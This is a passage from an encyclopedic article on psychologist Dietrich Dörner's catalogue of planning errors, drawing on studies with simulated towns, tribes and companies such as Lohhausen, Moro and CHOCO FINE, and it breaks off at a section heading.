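# Dietrich Dörner's catalogue of planning errors in complex systems

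## How Dörner studied planning, and where the list of errors comes from

Dietrich Dörner, a German psychologist and emeritus professor at the Universität Bamberg, studied how people plan and decide when they have to run a system too large and changeable to take in at once. From the mid-1970s on, he and his colleagues put volunteers in charge of computer-simulated towns, tribes and companies, and recorded what they did. Many of the plans went wrong, often in the same few ways. Dörner's catalogue of planning errors consists of these recurring patterns, which he gave names such as "ballistic decision" and "horizontal flight".

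Earlier laboratory research on problem solving had relied on chess and on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves disks between pegs. According to Buchner (1995), in *Basic Topics and Approaches to the Study of Complex Problem Solving*, critics found these tasks too simple and too static, and objected that the solver could see all the relevant information. Computers had just made it possible to use more complex tasks. The psychologist Joachim Funke, a long-standing critic and chronicler of research on complex problem solving, dates its start in Germany to Dörner's publications of 1975 (Funke, in *Komplexes Problemlösen*).

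### Why simulations

In *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität*, a lecture he gave in Berlin, Dörner (1983) reviewed the other ways of finding out how people handle complicated affairs. Politicians and managers don't much like being watched at work, and their biographies have gaps and often falsify events. Readers' letters to newspapers mainly showed that ordinary citizens thought they could do the politicians' job far better if they were allowed to. Dörner instead had ordinary people try such jobs in simulations.

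Studying real disasters has a different drawback, which is that an investigator who works backwards from an explosion or a bankruptcy will always find mistakes, because they know from the outcome where to look. Dörner and Güss (2022), in *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making*, point out that a sound decision can also end badly. For example, someone who takes up jogging to protect their heart may step into a hole and need foot surgery. In a simulation, the researcher records the decision before its results are known and can compare it with what other people did from the same starting position. Some hindsight remains, because the researcher knows how the program works and the participant does not. A choice that looks careless to the researcher may have been reasonable given what the participant had seen.

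Psychologists call such a simulated town, tribe or company a microworld. Microworlds are hard to run partly because they are large. CHOCO FINE, a simulated chocolate company in Vienna, has more than 1,000 variables, and a participant who tries to study them all will never get to running the company. The variables also affect one another. In Moro, which simulates a tribe of semi-nomads on the southern edge of the Sahel, deep wells and a campaign against the tsetse fly allow the cattle to multiply, but the larger herd then eats the pasture bare, and the grass does not grow back. Microworlds also change without the participant's intervention. In WINFIRE, forest fires start and spread with the wind whether or not the fire commander has given an order. Important facts can also be hidden. Participants in Moro learn the groundwater level only if they think to ask for it.

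Goals are another difficulty, because there are usually several and they are usually vague. Dörner noted in the lecture that people tend to state them as comparatives, such as making a housing estate "more homely" or traffic flow "better". He took this as a sign that they did not yet know exactly what they wanted. Once they spell the goals out, the goals may conflict, as when higher wages please a factory's workers but drain its capital. In his 1989 book *Die Logik des Misslingens*, Dörner also lists the participants' own ignorance and false beliefs about how the system works as a difficulty.

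Dörner and Güss, following a common scheme in the field, divide the handling of such a situation into six steps:

1. noticing that there is a problem
2. defining goals
3. gathering information and forming a picture of the situation
4. working out causes and predicting developments
5. planning, deciding and acting
6. checking the results and one's own part in them

People move back and forth between these steps and can go wrong at any of them. A planner may miss the problem, or act sensibly but never check the results.

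### Tanaland

An early and often retold study used Tanaland, a fictional developing country. The lecture cites Dörner and Reither (1978), *Über das Problemlösen in sehr komplexen Realitätsbereichen*, for the study. According to Terse Systems' blog summary of Dörner's book *The Logic of Failure*, participants had dictatorial powers and had to improve the people's wellbeing. They could review and change their policies six times over ten simulated years.

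They improved medical care and raised the food supply with artificial fertiliser, as well-meaning people would. Fewer people died, more children were born, and life expectancy rose. For the first three sessions everything seemed to be going well. Then, typically around the 88th month, famine broke out. The population dropped below its original level, the sheep, goats and cows died, and the land was barren by the end.

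The measures that produced the good years also caused the famine. With more food and better medicine, the population grew exponentially, by more each year. But groundwater was limited, and overgrazing by large herds wore away the topsoil, so these resources could not keep up with demand. A participant who looked only at the current figures saw nothing but improvement until the limit was close, though data that warned of the problem were available on request. One participant did reach a stable population with a better standard of living, so success was possible.

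Terse Systems adds that Dörner's team designed Tanaland so that most people would fail at it. If so, the number of failures is weak evidence of how often people fail at ordinary planning, and how they failed is more informative.

### Lohhausen

In the programme's largest study, each participant acted as mayor of Lohhausen, a small simulated German town. The simulation covered ten years of the town's life, and each participant worked through it in eight two-hour sessions. It had more than 2,000 variables, according to Buchner. Funke (2010) reports that 48 people took part, in *Lohhausen*, his foreword to a digital copy of the operating manual.

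According to the manual, Lohhausen had a watch factory, a bank, shops, doctors, schools and five types of housing. The mayor could change wages, working hours, rents, pensions, taxes and the price of the watches. Many measures took time. A new job at the bank took half a year to set up, and an extension to the building took a full year. Some help was not worth buying, such as a consultancy the bank could hire for 500,000 marks, which recommended higher pay for the bank's executives and lower interest for its savers.

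The mayor's only instruction was to make sure the town prospered. Participants did not use the computer themselves. They told an experimenter what they wanted done and asked him or her questions, and the answers they got were only as detailed as their questions.

Funke (1995) points out in *Experimental Research on Complex Problem Solving* that the study also contained a regular experiment. Two groups received different kinds of training and a third received none. The trained participants judged the training helpful, but they ran the town no better than the untrained group. Lohhausen became well known for a different comparison, between the mayors who succeeded and those who failed.

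In the 1983 lecture, Dörner described those differences, starting with how steadily the mayors kept their focus. He looked at how each participant's decisions were distributed across areas of town life and correlated that distribution from one session to the next. Successful mayors had fairly high correlations, and they knew roughly what mattered to them and kept at it. The unsuccessful ones worked more like a repair service, taking up whatever grievance was most conspicuous and dropping it as soon as a more conspicuous one appeared. When thinking aloud, they also jumped from topic to topic or got absorbed in some detail.

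In the early sessions, both groups asked questions in much the same way. Later, the successful mayors asked fewer but more detailed questions, and tended to repeat the answers in their own words. When told that 353 apprentices had no training place, for example, such a mayor would reply that 353 school-leavers had none, as if to absorb it.

The successful mayors made more decisions overall and more for each goal. To end the housing shortage, for example, a successful mayor would order building work and also arrange the financing, while a less successful one would take a single isolated measure. The successful mayors worked on several problems at once, but they were steady in the sense described above because they kept working on the same problems from week to week. They also stopped more often to examine their own thinking and ask whether their strategy suited the problem.

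Dörner told his audience that he was comparing extremely good participants with extremely bad ones to make the contrasts vivid. This shows the range of behaviour but exaggerates the differences, because it leaves out everyone in the middle and can make a modest tendency across all 48 people look like a sharp divide between two types. The direction of cause is also uncertain. A mayor whose town is falling apart has more emergencies to jump between than one whose town is thriving. The two groups' questions differed only later on, when their towns had presumably begun to differ too, which suggests that the state of a town may have affected its mayor's behaviour. Dörner himself attributed success and failure to the way people thought. He reported that neither intelligence nor educational background accounted for them, though later studies have complicated that claim.

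Experimental psychologists had a more basic objection, which was that after the first decision every participant is dealing with a different town, so the researcher no longer controls what anyone is responding to. Funke accepts this difficulty but thinks careful experiments can cope with it. Dörner answered the experimenters in 1989 with a parable about green turtles from outer space. Scientists put the turtles in a box, vary the lighting and establish that it explains 15 per cent of the variance in their behaviour. A child who has played with the turtles for a long time works out what they are doing. Dörner thus thought the way to understand a planner was to watch one person closely over a long period, and his error patterns come mostly from watching people this way.

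### A catalogue without an official edition

No single authoritative list of the errors exists. Dörner described them piecemeal, in papers from 1978 on, in the 1983 book on Lohhausen and above all in *Die Logik des Misslingens*, which appeared in English as *The Logic of Failure* in 1996. The names also vary. Methodism, the habit of applying a once-successful method without checking that it still fits, appeared as "methodical rigidity" in 2022, and withdrawal into a manageable part of the task is called "encystment", "entrenchment" or "horizontal flight".

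The most complete list is in the 2022 paper, which Dörner wrote with C. Dominik Güss, a psychologist at the University of North Florida. They name 24 errors and sort them by the six steps of planning, but the list has no separate entry for overdosing (applying a measure too strongly, typically because its effect is slow to appear), for vertical flight into plans and generalities, or for goal inversion, in which people give up a goal or adopt its opposite. Some entries also overlap. For example, thinking only of the present situation appears both as a failure to notice problems and as a failure in setting goals.

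Dörner and Güss drew their examples from three microworlds, chosen to be difficult in different ways.

| | CHOCO FINE | Moro | WINFIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's role | head of a chocolate company | development aid worker with a tribe of about 500 | commander of fire-fighting units |
| Variables | over 1,000 | 65 | 30 |
| Goal | raise profit and market share | improve living conditions | save forest and people |
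| Main difficulty | too much information | hidden connections, delayed effects | speed |
| Usual playing time | 1–2 hours | 1–2 hours | 15 minutes |
| Who played | managers | managers and 114 students | 535 students |

In CHOCO FINE participants work directly at the screen, with eight kinds of chocolate, six machines and a map of Vienna's 23 districts that shows each competitor's market share. The version of Moro used for these studies works more like Lohhausen, with a facilitator who answers participants' questions about 45 of the variables and enters their decisions into the program. The program allows 25 kinds of action, but participants get no list and have to think of measures themselves. If somebody proposes one that the program does not contain, such as developing tourism, the facilitator gives a plausible reason for refusing it. A game covers up to 20 simulated years. In WINFIRE the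 participant sends trucks and helicopters around a forest with small towns in it, and can have trees felled to stop a fire from spreading.

The 75 German and Austrian managers took part in groups during five training programmes. The 535 WINFIRE players were students in Brazil, Germany, India, the Philippines and the United States, who thought aloud while playing alone. Another 114 students from Germany and the United States played Moro alone. Dörner and Güss watched, took notes and described what they saw, comparing their role to an ethnographer's. They illustrate each error with one example, usually a single episode, then explain why it was an error and what might have caused it.

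They did not count how often each error occurred. They acknowledge that the paper therefore cannot show which errors are common or rare, or whether managers and students make different ones. The sample size can also be misleading, because the 649 students supply only four of the 24 illustrations, all from WINFIRE. Fifteen others come mainly from CHOCO FINE, which only the managers played. The remaining five come from Moro and concern teams, whereas the students played Moro alone. Most of the catalogue in its latest form therefore rests on what two observers noticed in the managers' training sessions.

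Researchers can count errors, at least in a simple microworld. In a separate 2015 study of WINFIRE, Güss and two colleagues measured participants' errors and found that the errors declined over time and predicted how well people performed.

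## Errors in intervening: side effects, overdosing, ballistic decisions and methodism

Four of the errors in Dörner's catalogue concern intervening. A planner may overlook the side effects of a measure, apply too much of it, never check the result, or keep using it after conditions have changed. One decision can combine several of these errors, but they happen at different points and call for different remedies.

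### Side effects and long-term effects

Side effects are unintended results of a measure, and long-term effects are results that appear only much later. Planners neglect both when they ask only whether a measure will do what they want. The psychologist Harald Schaub, in *Störungen und Fehler beim Denken und Problemlösen*, compares a system of connected variables to a sprung mattress, which wobbles in many places when someone presses on one.

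One team playing Moro read in its instructions that the tribe had too little water and that the tsetse flies had increased. Tsetse flies carry sleeping sickness, which kills cattle. Without discussing goals or strategy, the team had deep wells drilled and hired a company to spray insecticide. Both measures worked, and the herd grew. But the pasture had not grown with it, and the larger herd destroyed the pasture permanently.

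Dörner and Güss's account of this team ends with the ruined pasture. Famine would probably follow, because the Moros live mainly on millet and cattle, and the cattle need grass. The wells also pose a long-term risk, because heavy use can deplete the groundwater.

The team was right to provide water and protection from the flies, which the tribe needed. Its mistake was failing to manage the larger herd that these measures would produce, for example by selling cattle as their numbers rose. Another team considered enlarging the pasture but dropped the idea after finding that there was enough land for the existing cattle, overlooking that the herd might grow.

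A third team damaged its herd by selling too many cattle. It kept 1,000 and sold the rest, reasoning that a herd of that size growing at 25 per cent a year would produce 250 new animals, more than the 150 the Moros slaughtered. The sale brought in a lot of money at first. But young cattle do not breed, sleeping sickness killed some of the animals, and the growing tribe slaughtered more of them each year. The herd shrank sharply, and the team had to spend heavily to bring it back to the roughly 2,800 the tribe needed. The team's arithmetic was correct, but it had treated the growth and slaughter rates as fixed when both depended on other things.

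Even without knowing how the program works, anyone can tell that more cattle eat more grass. The point at which grass stops growing back is much harder to guess. It is therefore fairer to blame the first team for not watching the pasture than for not predicting its collapse.

### Overdosing

In overdosing, the planner acts, sees no change because the effect is delayed, and acts again before the effects of all these actions arrive. An overdose affects what the planner was trying to control, whereas a neglected side effect appears elsewhere in the system.

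Overdosing is the least documented of the four patterns. It has no separate entry in the 2022 list, and Schaub gives it only two sentences, under the heading "wrong dosage", which also covers measures that are too weak. The main evidence for it comes from an experiment.

In *Heurismen beim Umgang mit einem "einfachen" dynamischen System* (1987, published as a journal article in 1988), Reichert-Lieberknecht and Dörner asked people to control the temperature of a cold store by hand. As Andresen and Schmid describe the task in *Transfer beim Umgang mit einem einfachen dynamischen System*, participants adjusted a single setting to bring a single temperature to a target. The task was difficult because the temperature also changed on its own, followed a non-linear course and responded only after a delay. Doctors face a similar problem when they adjust blood sugar with insulin, as do central banks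 when they steer the economy with interest rates.

Participants had trouble even with this small system. Strohhecker lists their failures alongside the poor results from Lohhausen and other simulations in *Illuminating the Logic of Stock Management Failure*, but does not say how many people failed or how. The failures alone therefore do not show that participants overreacted, since someone who reacted too weakly or at random would also have missed the target.

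A delay can turn sensible corrections into an overdose. In this example, which uses invented numbers rather than data from the experiment, the temperature changes only when the operator changes it. The store is at 10 degrees and the target is 4. At each step the operator orders a correction equal to the current gap, and every correction takes effect two steps later.

| Step | Temperature | Correction ordered | Correction taking effect |
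|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −6 | none |
| 1 | 10 | −6 | none |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | −6, from step 0 |
| 3 | −2 | +6 | −6, from step 1 |
| 4 | −2 | +6 | 0, from step 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | +6, from step 3 |
| 6 | 10 | −6 | +6, from step 4 |

From there the cycle repeats indefinitely. The error occurs at step 1, when the thermometer still shows 10 and the operator orders another 6 degrees of cooling although the first 6 have yet to take effect. Each order matches the gap on the display, but together they total twice what the store needs. An operator who counts the corrections already ordered will order nothing at step 1, and the temperature will run 10, 10, 4, 4 and stay at 4.

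Smaller doses also help. Suppose the operator corrects only a share *k* of the gap each time. The gap then follows the rule

gap(t+2) = gap(t+1) − *k* × gap(t)

With *k* = 1 this gives the endless cycle in the table. With *k* = ½ the temperature runs 10, 10, 7, 4, 2.5, 2.5, 3.25, 4 and soon settles. With *k* = 2, which an impatient operator might try, it runs 10, 10, −2, −14, −2, 34. For any *k* above a quarter, each step multiplies the size of the swings by √*k*, so they die out if *k* is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

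Other studies confirm that people handle delays badly. Strohhecker cites the management scholar John Sterman's work on the "beer game", a simulated supply chain in which teams ran up costs averaging ten times the benchmark. The players misjudged the time lags, among other things. One possible reason is that people do not understand how inflows and outflows add up over time. Strohhecker tested this with 79 business students, who managed a stock of pump parts that took three weeks to make. They averaged 49 per cent on simple questions about accumulation. Those who scored higher also managed the stock better, but the link almost vanished once Strohhecker controlled for intelligence and economic knowledge. Such closely related abilities are hard to separate in so small a sample, so the result weakens this explanation without ruling it out.

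Andresen and Schmid investigated why people control a system like the cold store better when they can see a graph of its past course. The graph might reduce the load on memory, or it might help people discover a strategy. They had 80 people control the cold store for 100 time steps, half with a graph and half without. Everyone had already controlled a palm house that worked by the same rules, again with or without a graph. If a graph helps people discover a strategy, those who had one for the palm house should also do better in the cold store. The published abstract describes this test but not its result.

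### Ballistic decisions

A ballistic decision is one that the planner carries out and then neither checks nor corrects. The name compares it to a cannonball, which nobody can steer after firing. Schaub points out that this comparison understates the planner's fault, since most decisions can still be steered. He adds that in a large organisation an order may get lost on the way down or arrive in a different form, and a manager who has forgotten the order finds out late or not at all.

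One Moro team developed a detailed campaign to change what the tribe ate, and spent a lot of money on nutrition specialists and other measures. In the following simulated year, the team turned to other problems and never checked what the campaign had done. The campaign had a large effect. The Moros ate less beef, so the team could have sold more cattle.

The campaign was a success, and Dörner and Güss describe only a missed opportunity. But surplus cattle are also a danger in Moro. If the Moros slaughter fewer animals and nobody sells the rest, the herd can grow until it destroys the pasture, as happened to the team with the wells. A planner who does not check results will miss side effects as well as the main effect.

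The nutrition team failed to check the effects of its measures. The operator in the cold-store example makes a different error, reading the thermometer and responding to it at every step but forgetting earlier orders.

Planners can also check the results of a measure and misread them. Another Moro team, which was spraying against the tsetse fly, compared the fly counts from one year to the next. The count had risen from about 30,000 to 30,500, so the team concluded that the insecticide was useless and stopped using it. The fly population then rose, with catastrophic results for the cattle. The spraying had been holding the number of flies constant when they would otherwise have multiplied.

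Dörner and Güss list this as a misinterpretation of information, separate from ballistic action. The team had compared this year's flies with last year's instead of with the number there would have been without spraying, which can't be observed directly. The count would also have stayed constant if the insecticide were useless and the fly population stable, so the team's conclusion was hasty but not absurd. The team could have stopped spraying in a small area first, if the program allowed that, or asked how fast the flies had been increasing before. Schaub notes that it is generally hard to check whether measures work in such systems, because they take time to work and many other influences obscure their effects.

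### Methodism

Methodism is the unchecked reuse of a method that once worked. Dörner took the word from the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz. Dörner and Güss equate methodism with the Einstellung effect, which the psychologist Abraham Luchins described in 1942.

Luchins asked people to solve puzzles by measuring out water with three jars. The same roundabout procedure solved a series of these puzzles, and many people then kept using it when a shorter one would do. For instance, to get 20 units from jars holding 23, 49 and 3, they would fill the largest jar and pour off 23, then 3, then 3 again, when they could have filled the 23-unit jar and poured off 3. The old procedure only wastes effort in that puzzle, but in a microworld a method that worked before may not work at all.

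A team running CHOCO FINE, the simulated chocolate company, looked into its weak sales and correctly concluded that it was not getting enough orders. The measures it took to increase sales succeeded. Later another product sold badly, and the team took the same measures again, but they had no effect because this time the company had too few sales representatives. The team had not checked for this because, as one member put it, they already knew how sales worked.

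The team had diagnosed the problem properly the first time, and its success then seemed to make a second diagnosis unnecessary. Schaub observes that success makes people conservative, and he advises planners to work out why a method succeeds while it still does. Methodism is a failure to examine the situation before deciding, whereas a ballistic decision is one whose effects nobody checks afterwards.

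Dörner and Güss use the idea more widely than this definition suggests. They classify the sales episode as "overgeneralization of a successful plan" and apply "methodical rigidity" to groups that calculated the profit margin on each kind of chocolate and then produced more of the most profitable ones. Margins shift with costs and sales, and the written instructions had explained the limits of the calculation. They also apply the term to a team that copied a competitor's milk chocolate. The competitor appealed to young professionals, and the copy attracted neither them nor the team's existing customers. This example stretches the term, because the recipe had worked for the competitor and the team had no past success of its own to repeat.

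### When the same behaviour is right

Any of these behaviours can also be right. Routines save time, which firefighters need when a forest is burning. An emergency may require a strong measure, and nobody can trace every side effect before acting or follow up every decision afterwards.

Schaub holds that behaviour is an error only when measured against a standard that somebody has chosen. When he writes that a planner "should" do something, he means that it usually leads to a better result. Dörner and Güss likewise judge behaviour by how well it fits the situation. They allow that acting without a plan may be acceptable under extreme time pressure when everything else is lost, and that dropping a product may be sensible after a dramatic fall in sales, but not after a slight one.

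In a 1990 article excerpted in *Dietrich Dorner collected quotes* (2021), Dörner argued that people cannot learn strategic flexibility as a few general principles. They have to learn many small "local" rules, each of which applies in a limited area. The two tsetse cases support this. Spraying insecticide contributed to one team's disaster because nobody controlled the growing herd, while another team caused its own disaster by stopping. A general rule for or against insecticide would have failed one of the teams.

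This position is reasonable, but it makes the catalogue harder to test, because hindsight again affects what an observer counts as a misfit. Dörner and Güss list both overplanning and underplanning as errors, so almost any amount of planning can look wrong afterwards. Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding in advance which actions count as errors and then checking whether the people who commit them do worse.

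### Counting errors in WINFIRE

*Strategies, tactics, and errors in dynamic decision making in an Asian sample* (Güss, Tuason and Orduña, 2015) reports a study in which 103 students in the Philippines played the same 11-minute game twice in the fire-fighting simulation WINFIRE. Two trained observers sat behind each student and counted four predefined kinds of error.

In the first game, none of the errors correlated significantly with the share of forest the students saved. The game was so difficult that most of them scored about equally badly. They saved 50 per cent of the forest on average, compared with the 45 per cent that would have survived without intervention. In the second game, the average rose to 63 per cent, and two of the errors were associated with clearly worse results.

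| Error | Correlation with forest saved, second game |
|---|---|
| Dealing with one fire while others burned | −0.47 |
| Giving wrong or incomplete commands | −0.25 |
| Sending units to ground that had already burned | −0.15 (not significant) |
| Sending distant units instead of nearby ones | +0.18 (not significant) |

A correlation of −0.47 means that attention to a single fire statistically accounts for about 22 per cent of the variation in results. Prompt action mattered more, since the number of helicopters a student sent within ten seconds of a fire's start correlated at 0.58 with the forest saved, while the total number of commands hardly mattered (0.11). Students made single-fire decisions and command mistakes less often in the second game than in the first.

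The link between single-fire attention and poor results may partly run in reverse, because observers could record this error only while other fires were burning, and students who put fires out quickly gave them fewer chances to do so. The figure for distant units was positive, although the researchers had expected this error to do harm. Students who committed it also tended to send more trucks, which may have made up for it.

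None of the four errors is among the patterns in this section. The nearest thing to evidence on methodism is that 25 of 89 students played both games in the same slow, single-focused way, while 31 switched from that style to a more active one. Güss and colleagues connect such persistence with Luchins's work. But methodism in Dörner's sense begins with a success, and these students had not succeeded in the first game by playing slowly.

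More recent work has compared overall results instead of counting errors. In *Breaking through the 'wall of complexity' in a politically themed microworld*, Béchard, Hodgetts and colleagues (2025) asked elected officials and members of the public to govern a simulated country, win re-election and keep the country's finances stable. The officials generally reported more political knowledge but did no better than the public, and both groups did only slightly better than randomly generated decisions. The comparison does not show whether the officials overdosed, neglected side effects or went wrong in some other way.

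Training studies can give stronger evidence than correlations that errors cause failure. In *Some Evidence for the Effectiveness of a Brief Error Management Training*, Hermida and Güss gave half of their participants a brief training on 16 frequent errors. Of the participants, 76 worked on CHOCO FINE and 99 on WINFIRE. As the title indicates, the study found some evidence that the training worked. If people do better after learning to avoid certain errors, this suggests that the errors cause failure, although a warning about errors may also just make people more careful in general.

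## Errors of avoidance: horizontal flight, vertical flight and goal inversion

Dörner described several ways in which planners stay busy or satisfied while leaving the main problem untouched. In horizontal flight, they withdraw into a familiar, manageable part of the task. In vertical flight, they withdraw from the actual situation into plans, ideas or generalities that they no longer check against it. In goal inversion, they give up a goal or adopt its opposite, which can make a failure look like a success.

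In his 1983 lecture, Dörner used "flight" for any movement away from the problem, and his examples were switching to another problem area and escaping into inner fantasy worlds. These correspond roughly to the horizontal and vertical flight of his later book. He reported that unsuccessful participants had a statistically significant tendency towards flight and aggression. Some developed headaches, or forgot or overslept their appointments. Others debated the purpose of the experiment with the experimenter, or tried to hand their insoluble problems to another authority. Dörner did not break the result down by type of flight, so it supports a general link between failure and avoidance but provides little evidence about any single pattern.

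### Horizontal flight

The standard example comes from the simulated town of Lohhausen. According to the lecture, its mayors had to choose among important and unimportant problems that they learned about at the start, such as high youth unemployment, poor transport links and a swimming pool that needed new tiles.

In *Die Logik des Misslingens*, Dörner compares horizontal flight to tending a small, well-known garden in one corner of the field. He describes a mayor who concentrated on how easily the town's old people could make telephone calls. The mayor calculated the average walking time to every existing telephone box and used a ruler to work out where new ones should go, which left no time to plan for the town's main problems.

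Better access to telephones would have helped the old people, and the mayor's calculations may well have been correct, but they displaced work on other problems. The mayor's reason for choosing telephone boxes is less clear. "Flight" implies that the other problems were too daunting, but the mayor may sincerely have thought that telephone boxes came first. Scattered Thoughts, a blog with a reader's notes on the English edition of the book, classes a similar tendency, working on whatever feels comfortable, as poor prioritisation.

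One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the person would still choose this subproblem if it were equally important but unfamiliar. If the mayor would have dropped the telephone boxes once they required unfamiliar work, such as negotiating with a bank, familiarity was the attraction. Nobody can answer this for a single mayor after the event, but researchers could test it on groups by giving the same town to accountants and to nurses and seeing whether each group found its own field the most urgent. Since the town would be the same, a consistent difference would have to come from the participants.

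Even then, the choice might be sensible, because people solve familiar problems faster and so have a good reason to specialise. But a specialist relies on others to do the rest, and Lohhausen had only one mayor. The mayor could reasonably have spent an afternoon on telephone boxes after dealing with youth unemployment or setting aside time for it.

### Getting stuck and drifting

Dörner and Güss describe encystment, or getting stuck in detail, as dealing too thoroughly with a small aspect of a complex problem and neglecting the main aspects. The telephone boxes fit this description too, and encystment overlaps heavily with horizontal flight. The difference is that horizontal flight concerns which area a person works on, while encystment concerns how deep they go. Someone can get stuck in the details of the most important problem, or flee into minor jobs and do them superficially.

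Sales are central to CHOCO FINE, a simulated chocolate company. But a manager who studies the sales of all eight chocolates in all 23 districts of Vienna has 184 figures to absorb for each month. Dörner and Güss think it is enough to start with where the company sells most and least, and then look at the customers there.

Some groups playing Moro, the simulation of a Sahel tribe, had three hours to cover 24 simulated months and made no decisions in the first 90 minutes. Long preparation can help, but part of what these groups needed to know was how the system develops over time, and they could only see that once the simulation was running.

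Thematic vagabonding looks like the opposite of encystment. A planner starts on one measure, gets distracted by another, thinks of a third and then finds that it depends on a fourth, so none gets planned properly. Lohhausen's unsuccessful mayors showed both habits. The successful participant Dörner used for comparison in the lecture also went into detail, but stayed with a topic for long stretches and came back to it afterwards.

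That return to the main topic is a helpful sign because an observer can record it without guessing at anyone's motives. A mayor who spends twenty minutes on the cost of window frames is doing detailed work if the next topic is the housing shortage again, but may be stuck if it is door handles.

Vagabonding may also lead to flight. According to the psychologist Gesine Hofinger, in *Entscheiden in komplexen Situationen*, people who deal only with the latest problem fall behind events and then become more inclined to flee. If she is right, the same mayor could drift between topics in the third session and retreat to the telephone boxes in the sixth. A study that gave each mayor a single label would miss this change.

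### Vertical flight

Dörner defines vertical flight as dealing only with a docile "image" of reality in one's own mind, and no longer with reality itself. In this image every plan works. One form is what German psychologists call *Projektmacherei*, or project-making, in which someone works out projects in great detail but never carries them out, and so stays busy without affecting the system.

The mayor with the ruler was still dealing with Lohhausen. New telephone boxes would have shortened walks in the simulated town, and a site visit could have shown that a calculation was wrong, so horizontal flight still produces feedback, though about a minor matter. In vertical flight, a mayor who spent the same sessions designing an ideal policy for old age and never ordered anything would get no feedback, because the policy would never be tried in the town. A ballistic decision also leaves the planner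 without feedback, but there the planner has acted and failed to look at the result.

All planning takes place in an image of reality, so time spent there does not distinguish vertical flight from ordinary planning. Early in his lecture, Dörner said that humans could reshape their surroundings because they could play actions through in their minds. Planning becomes vertical flight when the planner never returns to the actual situation. A planner who has set a date for the first step and can name a fact that would change the plan is probably still responding to that situation.

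Some of Dörner's participants debated the purpose of the experiment, which is a borderline case of vertical flight. It fits the definition because the participant turns from the town to generalities, but someone who has spent hours in front of a simulation may have good reason to ask what it is for.

In the 2022 list of 24 errors, the entry closest to vertical flight is "denial of reality". One CHOCO FINE team kept discussing its competitor Vienna Style as the market leader after another firm, Cocoabury, had overtaken it with very low prices, mainly in poorer districts. The pie charts on the marketing screen showed Cocoabury's growth. Dörner and Güss suspect that the team was afraid it couldn't cope with the actual market. It may also have simply overlooked the charts because there was so much else to read.

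### A shift in the meaning of "horizontal flight"

The 2022 list includes "overplanning and horizontal flight", but its example does not fit the older meaning well. A CHOCO FINE team wrote a detailed production and sales strategy with many medium-term and long-term goals, then could not carry it out because events in the simulation took a different course. Dörner and Güss describe this as planning for a reality that nobody knows will exist.

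Production and sales are central to a chocolate company, and the team had retreated into an imagined future, which is closer to vertical flight. Yet the summary table in the same paper defines the error as detailed planning for a controllable domain that is not central to the problem, which is the older meaning of horizontal flight.

The paper also applies the term to a player of WINFIRE, the fire-fighting simulation, who sent trucks and helicopters to one fire and had trees felled around it while two others spread towards the cities. This is closer to the original idea, because the fire he fought was a real problem within the simulation. But one fire is no more familiar than another, so the attraction must have been that a single fire seemed manageable. The useful question here is therefore whether he chose the fire because it was the most dangerous or because he thought he could put it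 out, rather than whether he would have chosen an unfamiliar problem.

Detailed planning was linked to flight before 2022. Hofinger puts horizontal and vertical flight in a single entry and says that planning becomes an escape when people plan what they are good at or try to prepare for every last detail. Dörner and Güss similarly say that the overplanning team fled into what it knew best, which was making plans. On this reading, the familiar corner can be an activity as well as an area.

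This is a fair extension of the idea, but it treats vertical flight as a special case of horizontal flight and so loses a useful distinction. The two errors need different remedies, which general advice to "stop fleeing" would not provide. The mayor with the telephone boxes needs to look at the rest of the town, while a team lost in its five-year strategy needs to try something small and see what happens.

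The team in the example may also simply have made a bad forecast, planning carefully for a stable market and then meeting an unstable one. To call it flight, an observer would need some sign that the team was using the plan to put off dealing with the company, such as refusing to change the plan after the first surprise.

### Goal inversion

Dörner's book describes two forms of goal inversion. In one, a planner with conflicting goals gives up one of them, or even starts to pursue its opposite. A mayor who finds that higher wages are draining the watch factory's funds may forget about wages, or begin to cut them as if low pay had been the aim. Giving up part of one goal for another is often unavoidable, but it becomes an error when the planner no longer notices the loss. Scattered Thoughts mentions that planners also handle such conflicts badly when they concentrate on one goal at a time and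 so swing back and forth between them.

The other form comes after a disaster, when the planner relabels the harmful result as desirable. In one of Dörner's experiments, a participant was supposed to help a simulated tribe but caused a very high death rate. The participant said the aim had been to improve the population structure.

Scattered Thoughts retells the case slightly differently, in what seems to be a paraphrase, with the planner calling the famine desirable because it will correct a population imbalance. No record of the game could refute that value judgement, but an observer can compare the claim "That was my aim" with what the participant said and did before the deaths.

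Another participant, whom Dörner quoted in the lecture, responded to a famine by saying that the people would have to tighten their belts and suffer for their grandchildren. Dörner listed this remark with the aggressive reactions. It is not quite goal inversion, because the speaker still regards the famine as suffering and claims only that it will be worth it.

All these participants knew that nobody had really died, and some may have been joking, since gallows humour is common when a game goes badly wrong. A participant's next action would be more informative than the remark. Someone who jokes about the population structure and then urgently buys food has not given up the original goal.

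A subgoal can also replace the main goal without any inversion. A development worker may decide to build a dam to improve irrigation, then put so much effort into it that the dam becomes the purpose of the project. The worker has lost sight of the tribe's welfare without rejecting or redefining it. This also differs from horizontal flight, since the dam may be difficult and unfamiliar, and it began as a sensible step towards the goal.

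In the 2022 list, the error closest to goal inversion is what Dörner and Güss call "secondary goals determine actions". A WINFIRE player read in the instructions that the mayor lived in one of the cities. He said the mayor did nothing for the people and decided to let the mayor's house burn. The whole city burned down, and the fire spread to the forest. The player had reversed part of his task, which was to save the forest and the people in it. But he announced his new goal before the fire did its damage, so he was not excusing a result he had failed to prevent.

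### Honest revision or excuse

Changing a goal is often right, so a changed goal is weak evidence of avoidance by itself. People start with vague goals and learn more about the system as they go, and anyone who commits to final goals too early cannot adapt when the situation changes. Dörner recommends making goals as concrete as possible, but adds that muddling through is better than doing nothing when they can't be made concrete.

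Timing is better evidence. The later remark would be more credible if the participant with the dying tribe had mentioned the population structure or asked about its age distribution before the deaths. Dörner's team recorded participants' questions, deliberations and decisions on audio or video tape, so researchers can look for such signs in experiments of this kind. They could also ask participants to write down their goals at the start of each session, although this might make people stick to their goals more than they otherwise would.

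An honest revision of the goal admits that the old one was not met, as in "I wanted to keep them alive, I failed, and now I will try to stabilise the survivors." The remark about population structure leaves the failure out. A researcher could also show the participant an anonymous record of another player's game with the same number of deaths. A participant who calls that result a disaster but their own a success is probably making an excuse.

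A participant whose account contradicts the tapes may sincerely believe it, because people can misremember what they wanted once they know how things turned out.

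## The explanation: protecting the sense of competence

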